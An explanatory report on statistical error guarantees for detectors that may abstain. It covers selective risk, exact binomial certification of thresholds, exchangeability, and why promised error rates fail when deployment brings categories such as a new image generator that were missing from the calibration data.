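# Detectors facing categories absent from calibration: what happens to their promised error rates

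## What does a calibrated detector promise, and on what condition?

A detector is a program that decides whether an input belongs to a class its operator cares about, such as synthetic photographs, the sounds of failing pumps, malicious files, or attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Most detectors work in two stages. A trained model turns the input into a single number, called the score, and the detector then makes its decision by comparing the score with a cut-off, called the threshold. The operator chooses the threshold after training, using a separate set of labelled examples, called the calibration data, to count the mistakes each possible threshold would have made.

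That count lets the operator promise an error rate, such as at most 5% of genuine photographs flagged or at most one answer in ten wrong. The promise can rest on sound mathematics and still fail in use, often when the detector meets a category of input that the calibration data lacked, such as a new image generator or an unfamiliar type of machine. Understanding why requires the exact terms of the promise, which covers less than it seems to.

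A newsroom might use a detector to screen the pictures readers send in. The detector gives each picture a suspicion score and labels it "genuine" if the score is at or below a threshold λ. If the score is above λ, the detector labels the picture "undecided" and a person looks at it. The mistake that matters is labeling a fake "genuine". Zhou and Wang (2026) study this kind of detector in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, along with one that uses sound to detect machine faults.

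In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed the "reject option", which lets a system decline to answer, as a trade-off between the error rate and the share of inputs rejected. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to modern image classifiers. The user sets an error rate, and the classifier abstains as often as needed to meet it. In one experiment on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, they guaranteed a 2% error rate with probability 99.9% while the network still answered almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

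### Coverage, selective risk and the three budgets

Two quantities describe a detector that may abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

C = P(answered)

R = P(wrong given answered) = P(wrong and answered) / C

In the newsroom, C is the share of pictures with scores at or below λ, and R is the share of fakes among them. Lowering λ makes the detector more cautious, so C falls. R usually falls too, but it can rise if a few fakes have the lowest scores of all, because they then make up a larger share of the pictures that remain.

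The division by C is easy to overlook. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) studies software that sorts user requests by intent and uses "risk" for the undivided quantity, P(wrong and answered). Controlling this quantity is legitimate, but the guarantee is weaker when coverage is low. On Basu's smaller dataset, several methods certify a 10% budget while answering 18.5% of requests. The certificate alone would therefore allow about 54% of the answers to be wrong (0.10/0.185).

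Operators also promise other error rates, which differ in their denominators. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it passes. Selective risk is the share of answered inputs, benign or harmful, that it gets wrong. If the newsroom's detector passes 90% of genuine pictures and 20% of fakes, and "undecided" counts as a flag, the figures for 1,000 pictures under two different mixtures of genuine and fake are as follows.

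| Quantity | Share of which inputs | 900 genuine, 100 fake | 500 genuine, 500 fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | all pictures | 83% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | genuine pictures | 10% | 10% |
| Miss rate | fakes | 20% | 20% |
| Selective risk | answered pictures | 2.4% | 18.2% |

The detector is the same in both columns. The false-positive rate and the miss rate are each computed within one class, so they don't depend on the proportions of the classes. Selective risk is computed across both classes and changes with their proportions. The calibration data required therefore depends on which rate is promised. Benign examples are enough for a false-positive budget and harmful ones for a miss budget, but a selective-risk budget needs both, in the proportions the detector will encounter.

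Which error rate to cap depends on which mistake does more harm. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, start with cancer diagnosis, where classifying a patient with cancer as healthy is far worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up. A classifier that minimises total error weights the two mistakes by how common the classes are, regardless of how harmful each mistake is. The Neyman–Pearson approach instead caps the rate of the more harmful mistake at α and then minimises the rate of the other.

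In conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of candidate labels, "coverage" usually means the share of inputs whose true label is in the set. This report calls that set coverage. A detector that always outputs the set {genuine, fake} has perfect set coverage but is useless to the newsroom. Basu tested conformal sets and an abstaining classifier on a dataset of requests with eight possible intents. At a budget of 10%, the conformal sets contained the true intent 90.4% of the time and held 1.67 intents on average, while the abstaining classifier gave a single intent for 94.0% of requests. The first percentage measures how often a set contains the true intent, and the second measures how often the classifier answers. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) combines the two ideas in a system that first decides whether to answer and then outputs a set, so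 both quantities apply to it.

### Observed error and certified error

Many practitioners choose λ by trying every threshold on the calibration data and keeping the most permissive one whose observed error is within budget. This gives no guarantee, for two reasons.

A detector's observed error rate is only an estimate, and the true rate can be higher. Tong, Feng and Li simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and, on each one, set the threshold so that the observed false-positive rate was at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. Searching over many thresholds makes the problem worse, because the one that looks best does so partly by chance. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, call this optimistic bias a winner's curse. According to Zhou and Wang, exceeding the declared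 error budget with such a threshold breaks no theorem, because the threshold was never certified to stay within it, and the harm comes from reading the budget as a guarantee.

A certified threshold answers to a stricter standard. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, state it in a form that much of the later work shares:

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here λ̂ is the threshold that the procedure chose, and α is the highest risk allowed. The failure probability δ limits how often a random draw of calibration data leads to a threshold whose true risk exceeds α. If many newsrooms each followed the procedure with their own random calibration set and δ = 0.1, on average at most one in ten would get such a threshold, and those newsrooms could not tell from their own calibration data. The guarantee is about the long-run error rate over future answers, so it does not mean that any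 single picture has a 90% chance of being genuine.

For the newsroom, with n labelled pictures in the calibration set, certification goes like this:

1. Sort the pictures by suspicion score. Each score is a candidate threshold, and the k-th candidate accepts the k least suspicious pictures.
2. For each candidate, count the fakes among the accepted pictures and compute an upper confidence bound on the true share of fakes at that threshold.
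3. Compute each bound at a stricter failure probability, δ′ = δ/n, to pay for having n candidates.
4. Keep the most permissive candidate whose bound is at most α. If none qualifies, the detector answers "undecided" to everything.

The third step is the Bonferroni correction. Each bound fails with probability at most δ′, so the chance that any of the n bounds fails is at most n × δ′ = δ. All the bounds therefore hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the newsroom can use the same data to pick any qualifying threshold without invalidating the guarantee.

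A detector that never answers satisfies a certificate on selective risk, so the certificate alone is little evidence that the detector is useful. Yu and Liu (2026) address this in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* with a single certificate that bounds the selective risk from above and the probability of an answer from below.

### The exact binomial bound

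Everything now turns on the upper bound in step 2. At a fixed threshold, each accepted calibration picture is a fake with probability R, independently of the others. Given that k pictures were accepted, the number of fakes among them therefore follows a binomial distribution with k trials and success probability R. Suppose the newsroom finds x fakes. The upper bound is the value b at which a count as low as x would be just barely plausible:

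Σ (k choose j) b^j (1 − b)^(k−j) = δ′, summing over j from 0 to x

If the true rate were higher than b, the newsroom would see x or fewer fakes with probability below δ′. The bound b is the upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) included charts for looking up the limits. The interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation, so the bound never fails more often than stated. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), it is by far the most widely used exact interval, and some regulators require exact intervals. Exact intervals are somewhat more cautious than approximate ones.

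The simplest case is a clean one, with no fakes among the k accepted pictures. Lecture notes from MIT use the zero case to show what goes wrong with the textbook approximation, which puts the observed rate into a normal formula: with no errors in the sample, its upper limit is also zero, as if the sample had proved that errors never happen. The exact bound behaves sensibly. With x = 0 the sum has a single term, (1 − b)^k = δ′, and the requirement b ≤ α becomes

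k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − α))

If the newsroom has n = 200 calibration pictures and δ = 0.1, the correction makes δ′ = 0.1/200 = 0.0005, and ln(1/δ′) is about 7.60. For α = 0.10 the denominator is 0.1054 and the quotient 72.1, so the newsroom needs 73 accepted pictures with no fakes among them. For α = 0.05 the denominator is 0.0513 and the quotient 148.2, so it needs about twice as many, 149 of the 200, again with no fakes.

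If one of the accepted pictures is fake (x = 1), the same formula raises the number of accepted pictures required from 73 to 96 at α = 0.10, and from 149 to 196 at α = 0.05. In the stricter case, the detector would have to accept nearly the whole calibration set with only one mistake. With so few pictures, certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires an observed rate far below that, here 1 in 96.

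A looser bound requires many more accepted pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded loss, adds √(ln(1/δ′)/(2k)) to the observed rate. Zhou and Wang calculate that, even with no errors, it needs 380 accepted pictures for α = 0.10 and about 1,520 for α = 0.05. With 200 calibration pictures, it cannot certify either budget, even for a perfect detector. They also compared the bounds on simulated data with a true error rate of 10%, 200 points and a failure probability of 5%. The average upper bound was 0.187 for Hoeffding and 0.143 for Clopper–Pearson. A third bound, which comes from the theory of betting, averaged 0.156 and has the advantage of also handling losses that are not simply right or wrong.

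For a false-positive budget the same binomial reasoning takes a neater form. Tong and colleagues sort the scores of n benign examples and place the threshold at the k-th smallest. The chance that the true false-positive rate then exceeds α is at most

v(k) = Σ (n choose j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summing over j from k to n

The certified rule uses the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ. Because k depends only on n, α and δ, the rule doesn't search over observed errors and needs no correction for doing so. With 200 benign pictures and both α and δ at 0.05, k is 196, so the threshold may flag 4 of the calibration pictures (2%), while the uncertified rule would allow 10.

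With too few benign examples, even the largest benign score is too low a threshold to certify. The minimum number again follows the zero-error formula, n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α). This gives 59 benign examples when α and δ are both 0.05, 29 when α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, and 45 when α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10. (The paper swaps the last two figures.) The minimum becomes a problem when the class that matters is rare. One of the paper's datasets, on the onset of state-led mass killings, has 6,365 observations but only 60 onsets. The method trains on half of the onsets and sets the threshold on the other 30. At δ = 0.1, 30 examples are too few to certify a miss rate below about 7.4%, whatever the threshold.

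### Paying less for the search

Dividing δ by the number of candidates is simple but stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same pictures. Geifman and El-Yaniv test fewer candidates by running a binary search through the sorted scores. With m calibration points, the search computes only about log₂ m bounds, each at δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. For 200 points that is 8 steps and δ′ = 0.0125, and the error-free run needed for α = 0.10 falls from 73 pictures to 42. However, their proof sketch applies the bound at each step as though the threshold had been fixed beforehand, when the search picks it from the same data. The full correction over all candidates is therefore more cautious.

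Learn then Test handles the general problem by testing, for each threshold, the null hypothesis that the risk there exceeds α. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold. The framework can use any testing method that limits the chance of even one false rejection to δ, such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing. Fixed-sequence testing orders the candidates without looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full δ, and stops the first time it fails to reject. Unlike earlier work on risk-controlling prediction sets, the framework does not need the risk to fall steadily as the threshold tightens, and selective risk does not always do so.

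Selective risk R is a ratio, which complicates the tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning each abstention a loss of α. The average loss over all inputs is then P(wrong and answered) + α(1 − C), which is at most α exactly when P(wrong and answered) ≤ αC, or equivalently when R ≤ α. The tests can therefore use an ordinary average over all n calibration points.

In Basu's experiment with 549 calibration requests and 100 candidate thresholds, fixed-sequence testing cut the Hoeffding margin from 0.079 to 0.046 and raised coverage from 73.8% to 94.0%, with a 10% limit on the undivided rate. That rate is safely near zero at the strictest threshold, so testing can start there. Selective risk requires a more careful choice of starting threshold, because even at the full δ = 0.1, no threshold can pass at α = 0.10 until it accepts 22 clean pictures. A newsroom that started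 with its strictest candidate would therefore fail the first test and certify nothing.

Auditors also need more labelled data when there is a choice of rules. Cieślak and Czyżewski consider a vendor who claims that some rule from a menu, fixed in advance, answers at least a share κ of inputs with a risk of at most α. To refute the claim, an auditor has to rule out every rule on the menu. The auditor needs about K(1 − κ)/(κγ²) labelled samples, up to logarithmic factors, when the menu is large, its rules each combine up to K intervals of the score, and every rule's risk exceeds α by only a small margin γ.

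With all of these methods, a poor score reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The score also doesn't have to be an accurate probability, which is what "calibrated" means elsewhere in machine learning. The classifier in Basu's study gave confidences between 0.15 and 0.65, although its accuracy was above 90%. Certified thresholds on those raw scores still stayed within budget on the test data in every configuration Basu tried on the two datasets with real scores.

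### Exchangeability

The methods do require the calibration data and later inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. If someone mixed the newsroom's 200 calibration pictures with the next day's submissions and removed the dates, no statistical test should be able to separate them better than chance. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this condition, and the binomial calculations above rely on that stronger assumption. Geifman and El-Yaniv make it too, as do Angelopoulos and colleagues. Tong and colleagues list it as a limitation of their method, under the name "sample homogeneity".

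The binomial bound uses the rate of fakes among accepted calibration pictures to limit R, the corresponding rate in the population they came from. The promise then applies the same R to the pictures that arrive next, and this is the only step that assumes the population has not changed. If R is different for the new pictures, the bound is still correct for the calibration population but may not hold for them. The literature calls these guarantees "distribution-free" because the population may have any shape, including one the operator knows nothing about, but it must be the same before and after the threshold is set.

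The procedure itself can also break exchangeability. Xu and colleagues point out that selection does this when the calibration inputs alone fix the rule for answering, because the new input then plays a different role and the accepted inputs are no longer interchangeable with it. One of their two algorithms fixes this by computing the answering threshold from the calibration inputs and the new input together, so that every input has the same role. The other uses only the calibration inputs, which takes less computation, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

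A researcher can guarantee exchangeability, whatever the pictures are, by pooling all the labelled pictures and splitting them at random into a calibration half and a test half. A newsroom cannot do this with next month's submissions, so it must assume that they will resemble its calibration set. It cannot check this assumption on the 200 pictures it has, because the assumption is about pictures that nobody has sent yet.

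## Why does the promise not extend to a category missing from calibration?

Suppose the newsroom collected its 200 calibration pictures in spring, and a company releases a new image generator in June. The June submissions include pictures that could not have been in the spring set, so the two sets are no longer exchangeable. The binomial bound does not limit the error rate on the new generator's pictures, because it was calculated from errors on the spring set, which contained none of them.

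How much this matters depends on what kind of category is missing and on which error rate the operator promised.

### New labels, new attacks and new benign inputs

Sometimes the missing category is a new label. A program that sorts customer requests into eight intents may receive a request with a ninth. Any of its eight answers would be wrong, so it can avoid a mistake only by abstaining. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, treat errors on new labels as a separate type, because a classifier may still be right about altered inputs that have familiar labels.

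A new image generator or attack family is a new subgroup of a known harmful label. The correct label is still available to the detector, which may catch all, some or none of the new examples. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which concerns decision systems built on language models, shows that a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on inputs that look familiar. A risk model fitted on two example shifts treated distance from the reference data as a sign of error. This worked for request sets with many intents, but failed on an easy set of new classes and on knowledge questions that resembled the reference data but got confident wrong answers.

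The missing category can also be benign, such as pictures from a new phone whose software sharpens faces in an unusual way. The detector may then flag many of these genuine pictures.

| Unseen category | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful subgroup (generator, attack family) | cannot change | can change | can change |
| New benign subgroup (camera, kind of traffic) | can change | cannot change | can change |
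| New label outside the closed set | undefined until the operator classes the label as benign or harmful | undefined for the same reason | can change; every answer on the new label is wrong |

The "cannot change" entries follow from the denominators, as long as the threshold and the familiar inputs stay the same. An operator who tightens the threshold to catch a new attack family will raise the false-positive rate.

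In the earlier example of 900 genuine pictures and 100 fakes, the detector passed 90% of the genuine pictures and 20% of the fakes, for a selective risk of 2.4%. If half of the fakes come from a new generator and the detector passes 80% of those, the miss rate rises to 50% and selective risk to 5.8%, while the false-positive rate stays at 10%. If instead half of the genuine pictures come from a new phone and the detector passes only 20% of those, the false-positive rate rises to 45% and the miss rate stays at 20%. Selective risk still rises, to 3.9%, because the detector passes the same 20 fakes as before but only 515 pictures in total, down from 830.

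A classifier that keeps its false-positive rate within a limit in one setting may exceed that limit in another if the benign inputs have a different distribution there (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025, *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*). Earlier theory on transferring such classifiers allowed only the other class's distribution to change.

A separate error guarantee for each class gives partial protection. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, limit the share of wrong answers among the answered inputs of each true class. Their guarantee still holds if the class proportions change, because it assumes only that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. A new generator breaks that assumption. Rava and Gang also warn that the pooled selective risk can be small while the error rate for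 one class is high. The newsroom's detector is an extreme example because its only answer is "genuine", so it is wrong about every fake it answers, even when the pooled figure is 2.4%.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Guarantees for a changing population usually assume that some part of it stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the label given the input does not. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and then given paintings of them. They use a different term, "semantic shift", for changes that typically bring in unseen classes.

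Under label shift, the class proportions change but the inputs within each class do not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor that flags about 0.1% of patients for months and then, one January, flags 5%. More people have the disease, but it looks the same on an X-ray. Covariate shift would be the wrong assumption if the only input were a cough, since a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic. (Liang and colleagues use "label-shifted" for inputs with entirely new labels, which is a different matter.)

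Both assumptions are usually paired with another, that every deployment input could have appeared in calibration. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves guarantees for both shifts by reweighting the calibration examples. Each example's weight is proportional to how common its input or label is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. The theorems require this ratio to be finite everywhere, a condition called absolute continuity. For labels, Lipton and colleagues say this means the training data should contain examples from every class. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the ratio has a fixed upper limit. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) says that most theoretical work on the two shifts needs the deployment inputs to lie within the range of the original ones.

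A missing category violates this condition. If the new generator supplies 5% of the June pictures and none of the spring ones, the ratio is 0.05/0, and no calibration picture can receive the extra weight.

The new generator arguably fits the definition of covariate shift, since whether a given picture is fake doesn't depend on the month it arrives. But covariate shift guarantees little without overlap between the two sets of inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem in which covariate shift holds and some classifier does well on both populations, yet a learner's error can still exceed 1/2 with probability above 1/2. The two sets of inputs must also resemble each other. Label shift doesn't hold for the new generator, because its fakes look different from those in the calibration data.

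### Two worlds with the same data

A different method would not remove the difficulty. Suppose the June submissions contain a cluster of pictures with a texture absent from the calibration set. These pictures could be genuine and come from a new phone (the "phone world"), or they could be fakes from a new generator (the "generator world"). The 200 labelled pictures and the June submissions are identical in both worlds. Only the true labels in the cluster differ, and the newsroom has none of those.

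1. Any rule for answering can use only the calibration data, the unlabelled submissions and perhaps some random numbers. These are the same in both worlds, so the rule gives the same answers with the same probabilities.
2. Let g be the share of the cluster that the rule labels "genuine" and f the share that it labels "fake". It abstains on the rest.
3. In the phone world the rule is wrong on a share f of the cluster. In the generator world it is wrong on a share g. The two error shares add up to f + g, which is the share of the cluster it answers.
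4. In at least one world, therefore, at least half of its answers on the cluster are wrong. To keep its mistakes to 5% of the cluster in both worlds, it can answer at most 10% of the cluster.

The newsroom's detector never answers "fake", so f = 0 and all its answers on the cluster are wrong in the generator world. A larger model or a better score would not help, because the argument covers every possible rule. Overall selective risk may still be within budget if the cluster supplies few enough of the answers, but the calibration data cannot ensure that.

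*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) states more generally that no method can guarantee better-than-chance accuracy without assuming some link between the old and new populations, even if a perfect classifier exists.

To break the tie, the newsroom needs something that rules out one of the worlds, such as an assumption that genuine pictures will always look like the ones in its calibration set. The phone world is then impossible, and the newsroom can safely call the cluster fake. Garg and colleagues similarly assume that each known class keeps its appearance, though the proportions of the known classes may change and a new class may appear. They show that either of two further conditions is enough to identify the new class. Under "strong positivity", each known class produces some inputs that no other class, including the new one,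 produces. Under "separability", the new class never overlaps with the known ones, and the proportions of the known classes must be recoverable from the inputs.

Chaudhari and colleagues also let the appearance of the known classes change, and strong positivity is then no longer enough. For any algorithm, they construct a case that satisfies strong positivity but has an expected error of at least one half. Their own method assumes that the new class is separable and that the known classes produce no inputs outside their old range. Pictures from a new phone can fall outside that range. A newsroom that relied on the second assumption would catch the new generator's fakes but also call the new phone's genuine pictures fake.

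The other option is to abstain. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) assume that one fixed function gives the correct labels in both training and deployment, and that it belongs to a known family of limited complexity. Their algorithm trains a classifier, then searches the family for alternatives that agree with it on the training data but often disagree with it on the unlabelled deployment inputs. It abstains wherever such an alternative disagrees, because the labelled data don't rule out that the alternative is correct.

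With high probability, the algorithm then answers only a small share of deployment inputs wrongly and rejects only a small share of training-like inputs, whatever the deployment distribution. The error here is the undivided rate that Basu used, not selective risk. The guarantee sets no absolute limit on how many deployment inputs the algorithm rejects, and it may reject all of them if they have no overlap with the training inputs. In one experiment, a version of the algorithm trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters rejected mostly capitals. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either making structural assumptions or allowing abstention on some inputs.

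Theorists have found similar limits on learning to recognise unknown classes. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems and identifies conditions under which learning is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that learning becomes possible in several of the negative cases under a weaker definition of learnability.

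### The formal result for guarantees within each class

Han, Qu and colleagues proved a version of the two-worlds argument for conformal prediction in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (July 2026). The promise is that, for each class, the predicted set contains that class with probability at least 1 − α when it is the true one. They assume the method has complete information about the old population's inputs and labels and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one, so a shortage of such data can't explain a failure.

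For the newsroom, the construction goes like this. Region B contains familiar-looking pictures, some of them fake. Region A contains the unfamiliar cluster, where "fake" fits less well according to the detector's score. In one world no picture in A is fake, and a strict threshold for including "fake" in the set is enough. In the other world every picture in A is fake, and the threshold must be looser. Let m be the share of all pictures that lie in A, and θ the share of all fakes that lie in A in this other world, with θ greater than α. A rule that keeps the promise in both worlds must include "fake" in the sets of at least a share (θ − α)/θ of the pictures in A. In the world without fakes in A, these inclusions are useless. They make the average set larger than the best possible by at least

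β = m(θ − α)/θ

If A holds 10% of all pictures, the fakes in B make up another 5%, and α = 0.10, then θ = 2/3. The rule must include "fake" for 85% of the pictures in A, even in the world where none of them is fake. This adds at least 0.085 labels to the average set.

A detector that always returns {genuine, fake} keeps the promise in both worlds, so the theorem rules out only a method that is both valid and as informative as possible in every world. It does not rule out guarantees that need no new labels but assume covariate shift, label shift or another link between the populations.

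Han and colleagues also tested how well thresholds set separately for each class on old data worked on real shifts, with a coverage target of 90%. On corrupted images, the worst class's set coverage was 67% with these thresholds, compared with 39% with a single shared threshold. When an action-recognition system moved to a dataset from a different sensor, average set coverage was 49%, and the worst class's was 0.1%. It was not possible to predict from the old thresholds alone which outcome to expect.

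### More calibration data from the old categories

Collecting more spring pictures would not help the newsroom. The two-worlds argument does not depend on the size of the calibration set, because the spring pictures would be identical in both worlds whether there were 200 or a million.

A larger calibration set makes a certificate easier to get. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many answered examples are needed for an 80% chance of certifying that at most 10% of answers are wrong, with an overall failure probability of 5%. If the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 examples, and fifty groups certified together need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, the fifty groups need 13,407 each. All of these examples must come from the population that the certificate covers.

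More old data can even make an overrun more likely. With only 200 pictures, the newsroom had to choose a threshold whose true error rate was probably well below the 10% budget, which left some room for errors on a new category. With unlimited spring pictures, it could certify a more permissive threshold whose true error rate is just under 10%. A few answers from a category with a higher error rate could then push the overall error rate over budget.

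More unlabelled June pictures would show how large the cluster is, but not whether its pictures are genuine. To find that out, the newsroom needs labelled pictures from the new population, and a guarantee for every class can require many of them. With 60 classes, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, Han and colleagues' method needs 74 labelled examples from each class before it can set a finite threshold for all of them.

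## How do a shift in coverage and a shift in selective risk differ?

When a new category appears, the detector may abstain on the new inputs, which leaves more work for people, or answer them wrongly, which can break the promised error rate. These effects depend on different things and can occur separately, so a rise in abstentions is not a reliable sign that errors will rise too.

### The mixture formula

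Suppose a detector has coverage C and selective risk R on its usual traffic. A new category then makes up a fraction ε of all inputs. The detector answers a fraction a of the new inputs, and a fraction r of those answers are wrong. The threshold and the detector's behavior on the old categories stay the same.

The old inputs now supply (1 − ε)C of the answers, counted as a share of all traffic, and (1 − ε)CR of the mistakes. The new inputs supply εa answers and εar mistakes. Adding these up gives the new coverage C′ and the new selective risk R′:

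C′ = (1 − ε)C + εa

R′ = [(1 − ε)CR + εar] / C′

Subtracting the old values gives the two changes:

C′ − C = ε(a − C)

R′ − R = εa(r − R) / C′

Coverage falls if the detector answers the new category less often than the old ones, whether or not the answers are right. Risk rises if the detector answers any of the new inputs and those answers are wrong more often than its answers to the old ones. The table shows four cases for a detector with C = 0.80 and R = 0.05, when the new category makes up a tenth of the traffic.

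| What the detector does with the new category | a | r | New coverage | New selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on all of it | 0 | no answers | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Answers all of it correctly | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.044 |
| Answers it as often as the rest, and half the answers are wrong | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.095 |
| Answers half of it, always wrongly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.112 |

In the first case only coverage changes. In the third only risk changes, and it almost doubles.

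The formula assumes that the old categories keep their proportions. If new inputs replace those from some old categories but not others, C and R must be the values for the old inputs that remain.

In the last section's example, the new phone's pictures replaced half of the old genuine ones, and selective risk rose. The rise came from removing those old pictures, since r = 0 for the new phone and adding its pictures could only lower the risk. The 550 pictures that remained had a selective risk of 4.7%, and adding the new phone's pictures brought it down to 3.9%.

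### When the budget breaks

An overrun occurs when R′ > α. Multiplying both sides by C′ and collecting terms gives

εa(r − α) > (1 − ε)C(α − R)

The right side is the unused part of the budget, meaning how many more mistakes answers on old categories could have contained without exceeding α. The left side is the number of mistakes on the new category beyond what the budget allows for that many answers. If r is at most α, the new category cannot cause an overrun, however common it becomes.

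With α = 0.10, the unused budget in the table's example is 0.72 × 0.05 = 0.036. The third case uses 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032 of it and stays just within the limit. The fourth would use 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and exceeds the limit, although the detector answers fewer of the new inputs.

The condition also shows how common a category has to be before it breaks the budget:

ε / (1 − ε) > C(α − R) / [a(r − α)]

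A large calibration set allows a threshold that leaves less room for errors on new categories. Suppose the detector accepts 80% of inputs from both the known categories and the new one (C = a = 0.8), is wrong on half of the new-category inputs it accepts (r = 0.5), and has a selective risk limit of 0.10. If a cautious certificate has kept selective risk on the known categories (R) at 0.01, the new category must exceed 18% of traffic to push overall selective risk past the limit. If a larger calibration set has let R rise to 0.09, 2.4% is enough.

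An experiment in *SHIFT-JEV* gives realistic values for a when r = 1. It removed the correct option from multiple-choice items, so every answer was wrong. Two versions of the abstention system, each run on two sizes of language model, abstained on only 17% to 41% of these items on average. At those abstention rates, a detector with C = 0.80, R = 0.05 and a 10% budget would exceed its budget once such items made up about 5% to 7% of traffic.

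### Detectors that answer little

When a detector answers only the cases it is most sure of, a new category that it answers confidently and wrongly can raise its selective risk sharply, because it has few correct answers to dilute the mistakes. With C = 0.10, R = 0.05, ε = 0.10 and a = r = 1, coverage rises to 0.19, and more than half of the answers concern the new category. Selective risk reaches 0.1045/0.19 = 0.55. With the other values unchanged, the detector with C = 0.80 has a selective risk of 0.17.

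If the limit on selective risk is 10%, this kind of category pushes the detector with 80% coverage over the limit once it exceeds 4.3% of traffic. For the detector with 10% coverage, 0.6% is enough. The undivided rate that Basu used, P(wrong and answered), makes the detector with 10% coverage look less affected, at 0.10 compared with 0.14 for the other.

This comparison holds a fixed, but a stricter threshold usually lowers a too. If a falls in proportion to C, inputs from the new category make up the same share of the answers, and the stricter detector is no more exposed to them. The danger is greatest when the new inputs get some of the most confident scores.

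Liang and colleagues mixed 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes with 17,256 photographs of other things. They ranked the pictures by the probability the classifier gave its top choice, a common confidence score. Over the most cautious thresholds, with coverage up to 10%, the average selective risk rose from 3.2% to 13.1% when the new pictures were included. With most of the scores they tested, risk rose sharply as coverage approached zero, almost to its level without abstention. A score based on the gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs did much better, with the average rising from 0.16% to 1.04%.

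In *SHIFT-JEV*, a small language model sorted banking requests into 77 intents and financial news into 20 topics. Even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident about, 30% to 60% were wrong. Tightening the threshold to accept only those decisions would have cut coverage by 95% and still left the risk far above 10%.

### What the operator can see

An operator can measure coverage without labels by counting how many inputs the detector answers. When coverage falls, the detector becomes less useful, and people notice because they have more inputs to check. Measuring selective risk requires the true labels of answered inputs, and normally nobody checks those inputs.

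Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures a week and its detector has coverage C = 0.80 and selective risk R = 0.05. In a normal week the detector answers 800 pictures and gets 40 wrong. Now suppose 100 of the pictures belong to a new category. If the detector abstains on all of them, it answers only 720 pictures, a conspicuous drop in coverage, but its risk is still the promised 0.05. If it answers the new pictures as often as the others and gets about half of them wrong, it still answers 800 but makes 76 mistakes, and the weekly count of answers would not show the increase.

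Averages over many trials can hide the problem in the same way. When Zhou and Wang held out whole groups in a simulation, average coverage fell only from 0.64 to 0.62, while the share of trials with an overrun rose from 0% to 27%. Monitoring coverage can still help detect a change in traffic, but it cannot establish that the error rate is within budget.

### A threshold carried into rain and distance

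Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a threshold chosen under one condition still performs as promised under another. Their detector finds cars in data from LiDAR, a laser sensor that automated vehicles use to measure their surroundings. They varied the distance, the weather or the dataset, but the objects were always cars, so the study is only indirect evidence about unseen categories.

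Four separately trained neural networks each draw boxes around the cars in a frame, which is a single point cloud from the sensor. If at least three of them find the same car, the system records a detection and computes two uncertainty scores. The spatial score rises when the networks' boxes differ more in position and size. The existence score rises when the networks' confidence that an object is there falls. If the chosen score is above the threshold, the system rejects the detection and doesn't pass it to the software that plans the vehicle's path.

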